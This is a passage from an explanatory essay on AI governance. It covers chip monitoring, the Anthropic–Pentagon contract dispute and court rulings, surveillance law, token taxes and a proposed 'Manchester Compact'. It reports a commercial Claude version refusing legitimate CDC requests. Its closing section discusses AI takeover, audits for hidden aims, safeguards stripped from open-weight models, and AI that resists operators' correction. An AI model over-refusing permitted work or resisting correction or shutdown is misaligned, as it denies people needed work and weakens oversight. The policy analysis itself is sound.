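Governments could verify an agreement on AI in a similar way. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. A data centre with 100,000 of them needs over 100 megawatts, about as much electricity as 80,000 American homes, so it is hard to hide. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) discusses an earlier proposal for an international registry of advanced chips, and notes that large cloud companies already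 record how much computing their customers use and whether they are training or running models.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check what a developer has trained. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model during training. Inspectors could then compare the snapshots with the developer's own records to see whether the training had followed the agreed rules, without having to read anyone's messages.

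This works best for the largest training runs. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, and better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability. Irwin and colleagues accept that a company running an open-weight model on its own computers could escape audits that rely on cloud companies. Inspecting data centres would also not stop someone from using a downloaded model at home to design a pathogen. But that person would still need DNA, so monitoring DNA suppliers, as Bostrom suggests, could catch an attack that chip inspectors missed.

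Chip monitoring could also turn into surveillance of people. An inspector who measures how much computing a data centre does learns little about its customers, but one who reads their prompts could learn their politics, illnesses and plans. Thiel's example of a dangerous remedy is a world government that controls all computers and logs every keystroke. An agreement would need to limit what inspectors could collect, and no single government should control the registry, because it could then deny chips to its rivals.

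### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that sells AI to a government can also try to limit surveillance through its contract. Anthropic tried this with the Pentagon, and a dispute followed.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

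In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exceptions. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI had enabled kinds of surveillance "that existing law was not written to address". For example, the government considers it lawful to use the commercial-data loophole that Patel describes, so a promise to use AI only lawfully would not rule out using it to analyse purchased records about Americans.

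The government mainly argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military operates, and that a company should have no veto. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call the company for permission if it needed an exception during an operation. He also worried that the company might disable its software. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

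The argument about democratic control is strong, because nobody elected Anthropic's executives. But it holds only if the law sets adequate limits, and Anthropic argued that surveillance law had fallen behind. The fear that Claude might stop working had less support. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, and that Anthropic had told the Pentagon it did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

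On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Hegseth signed the formal supply-chain risk designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the contract, writing that "we are very close here".

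Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so the company had to challenge him in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Temporarily blocks the first designation and the wider bans |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington (the D.C. Circuit) | Refuses to suspend the second designation during the case |
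| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Strikes down the first designation and the wider bans |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the second designation by two votes to one |

In March, San Francisco judge Rita Lin rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it (Washington Examiner, *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*, 2026). In August, she ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems. By then, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models.

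The second designation rests on a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read it to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, whatever their motive. Anthropic could not alter models it had delivered, but it trained each new version, and the Pentagon could not be expected to use old ones forever. The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a company openly enforcing its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would now have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

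On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court would probably grant it. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic was therefore excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 law but could work with other federal agencies.

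Both courts decided how the government may treat a company that refuses to help with AI mass surveillance of Americans. Neither decided whether the government may conduct that surveillance. Lin ruled that the government cannot punish the company for criticising it, but said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon can exclude a company for refusing a contract term, even if the company means well.

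The contract did little to limit surveillance. Anthropic could decline to help and make the disagreement public, but it could not stop the Pentagon from turning to a competitor. Amodei reportedly told employees that a "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival. Contract limits would work better if every company with a capable model insisted on them. The D.C. Circuit's decision makes that less likely, because a company that insists on limits now risks losing much more than one contract. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

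### Limits in law and in developers' rules

Unlike a contract, a law applies to every supplier. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned several uses of AI that could support a surveillance state. It prohibits building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet or security cameras, using software to infer people's political opinions or religion from their faces or other physical data, and social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment. Police may use live face recognition in public only for certain purposes, such as finding a missing child or preventing a terrorist attack, and usually need prior approval from a court or independent authority.

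The Act, including these bans, does not cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the agencies best able to watch a whole population may be exempt. The Act also has no general ban on using a language model to read messages that an agency already holds, so Europeans depend on privacy law and the courts for protection against this.

The US House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to close the commercial-data loophole, but the Senate did not pass it. Since April 2025, federal rules have restricted sales of large amounts of sensitive personal data to buyers linked to China, Russia and several other countries. American agencies can still buy such data about Americans.

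AI companies publish their own rules too. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, says nobody should use them for mass surveillance and humanity should stay in control of AI. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 forbids the model from helping anyone disempower most of humanity or seize extreme and illegitimate power. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

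A rule that a developer trains into a model, unlike a contract, can work even if the developer cannot see how customers use the model. But the model has to recognise misuse, and a request to summarise 500 messages could come from a company handling complaints or from a police force looking for dissidents. Refusals can also get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem.

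| Limit | Who enforces it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Regulators and courts | Exempts national security |
| US rules on personal data | Courts and federal agencies | Let American agencies buy from brokers |
| Contract terms | The company, if it learns of a breach | The government can choose another supplier |
| Rules trained into a model | The model itself | The model may misjudge a request, and the developer can retrain it |

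Developers' rules are a useful second safeguard but a poor substitute for law, partly because a government can run an open-weight model and train away its refusals. A government with a large enough majority can also repeal laws, and a dictatorship would probably both repeal the laws and retrain the model.

### Remedies for a gradual loss of power

Bans on surveillance would not stop people from gradually losing power. Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy for this loss of power, but they acknowledge that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent it.

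Governments could add to existing indicators of human influence by measuring AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of workers and owners, recording how many major business decisions AI makes, and tracking whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to understand. These measurements would warn that people are losing influence but would not prevent it by themselves.

**Limiting AI's influence.** Governments could require human approval for critical decisions, stop AI systems from owning property, or tax the income that AI generates. Kulveit and colleagues expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. If a rule is expensive, companies will look for ways around it, for example by having an employee approve everything an AI suggests. The limits would also need international agreement, because countries that keep people in charge would face competitive pressure.

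**Strengthening human influence.** People could have faster and more representative ways to make democratic decisions, AI delegates that argue for their interests, and better forecasts of where current trends lead. Giving voters more power might not be enough, because if AI had already changed what voters wanted, a direct democracy would turn those new preferences into law sooner.

**Aligning whole systems.** Kulveit and colleagues want research into how to keep institutions that combine people and AI responsive to human interests, which aligning each AI system separately would not guarantee. This is the most ambitious and least developed remedy. They say nobody yet has a convincing picture of what success would look like.

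### Token taxes

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a percentage charge on the price of the text and other model output that companies sell by the token. The companies would pay the tax to the country where the customer lives, so countries without AI companies of their own would also benefit. Small AI companies would be exempt.

Companies could cheat by reporting fewer tokens than they sold. The proposal makes cloud companies check the reports in up to three stages:

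1. They try to verify the number of tokens from outside the model.
2. If that fails, they charge a standard amount based on the average use of similar models.
3. If that also fails, auditors get access to the model's inner workings.

Researchers have not yet solved the technical problems in the first two stages, so for now the tax would depend on the third. Companies would resist that stage because it could expose their trade secrets.

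Irwin and colleagues answer several other objections. AI companies might move to countries with lower taxes, but the tax would depend on where their customers were. The United States might retaliate against countries that taxed its companies, as it threatened to do over European taxes on digital services, so a group of countries would have to act together. Higher prices could slow the spread of useful AI, so they suggest introducing the tax only after AI has begun to transform the economy.

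The design has two further problems. First, Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, because taxing business purchases could discourage investment. A furniture company that replaced its accountants with AI would therefore pay no token tax on their replacements, although this is the kind of change that weakens workers. Second, the tax is a percentage of the price, so revenue would fall if tokens became cheaper. Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computing power because a more efficient model would still produce the same number of tokens. But if competition cut prices by 80%, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Luna, those tokens would bring in only a fifth of the revenue.

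A token tax could replace taxes on work only if spending on tokens were very large. The US government collected about $4.4 trillion from personal income and payroll taxes in the 2025 fiscal year. Consumers would have to spend $4.4 trillion a year on tokens for a 10% tax to replace a tenth of that, which is about a fifth of what American consumers now spend in total. A general consumption tax would probably raise more, because it would also cover goods that AI helped to make, such as furniture.

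### How redistribution creates dependence

Whichever tax a government chose, it could use the money to support people who had lost their wages. This would protect them from poverty but could also weaken their political position. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution would shift the problem from the economy to the state. The government would depend on AI companies for revenue, and citizens would depend on the government for food and rent.

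A government that pays its residents can also cut the payments, as Alaska did on a small scale in 2016. The state invests some of its oil revenue in a fund that has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. During a budget crisis, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 payment by about half, to $1,022, and the state's Supreme Court ruled the next year that he had acted legally. Most Alaskans had other income, and in 2018 they elected a governor who promised larger payments. People who relied on the state for everything would have been in far more trouble, especially if the government could stop payments to anyone who joined a protest.

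Governments could reduce this dependence by protecting the income in a constitution, or by giving citizens their own shares in AI companies. A government would find it harder to take shares from millions of people than to cut a payment. But people could sell their shares, and a few buyers could end up with most of them. Many Russians sold the vouchers for state companies that their government gave them in the 1990s. Neither arrangement would protect citizens from a ruler who could ignore the courts.

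Without income redistribution, people who had no wages would still depend on others, either charities or whoever owned the machines. The best protection is to redistribute income while elections, courts and the press can still hold the government to its promises.

### Britain's proposal for a Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the agreement would call for human intervention in AI systems to be possible, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

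Burnham spoke a day after the government's AI Security Institute sent him a warning. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes the institute's leaders as saying there are "no known methods" for making sure a model always does what its developers intend. They also said that companies already use AI to develop new models, and that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work on more capable ones.

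The Compact mainly addresses AI that escapes human control, and its incident reports and independent checks would help against that danger. Its central principle does less about the other dangers because it does not specify which humans should be in control. A dictator with perfectly obedient AI would satisfy it, as would an economy in which a few owners controlled every machine and nobody else had any influence. To prevent these outcomes, the Compact would also have to require that citizens be able to challenge and replace those who control AI.

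Countries would sign a general principle more readily than a detailed agreement, but a promise to keep humans in control is hard to verify. One check would be to publish how often officials overrule AI systems, since someone who approves every decision within seconds is only formally in control.

### Safeguards that help against several outcomes

The table compares the likely effects of the main safeguards on three dangers. Its entries are judgements, and much would depend on the details.

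| Safeguard | AI takeover or an attack by a small group | Permanent dictatorship | Gradual disempowerment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surveillance of everyone | Could prevent some attacks | Makes it more likely | Weakens protest |
| International monitoring of chips | Helps against dangerous training | Helps if no single country runs it | Could help to enforce limits and taxes |
| AI that obeys every order | Helps against takeover but not misuse | Makes it more likely | Does little |
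| Freely available open-weight models | Make attacks easier | Spread power more widely | Give people AI of their own |
| Income from the state | Does little | Gives a ruler something to withhold | Prevents poverty but creates dependence |
| Independent audits of AI systems | Help | Help | Help if they cover institutions as well |
| Strong courts and a free press | Help to expose dangerous practices | Help | Help |

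Audits help against both takeovers and coups because both could depend on an AI system with a hidden aim. A test that reliably found such an aim would work whether the aim had arisen by accident during training or an executive had put it there. Courts and journalists also help against several dangers because they can challenge a reckless company, a president who wants to stay in office, or an agency that relies too much on software. But they have to be able to work without depending on the companies and agencies they investigate.

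Open-weight models involve a more difficult trade-off. They let a dissident use AI without a company or government watching, and they stop a few firms from controlling the technology. But they also let a terrorist remove a model's safeguards, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. One compromise is to release most models openly but hold back any that tests show could help someone make a weapon capable of killing millions. Deciding which models to hold back would be hard, and whoever decided would gain some power over everyone else.

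Obedience poses a similar problem, because it makes an AI takeover less likely but helps a dictator. An AI that resists whenever it thinks its operators are wrong might refuse to fire on a crowd, but it might also refuse to let people correct its mistakes. Developers could instead train a system to refuse to take part in serious abuses but never resist being switched off or retrained. A drone trained this way would not shoot protesters, but a dictator who controlled its training could eventually produce one that would. Outside inspectors would therefore need to check military AI regularly, and soldiers and judges would need the power to stop anyone who tried to remove its limits.
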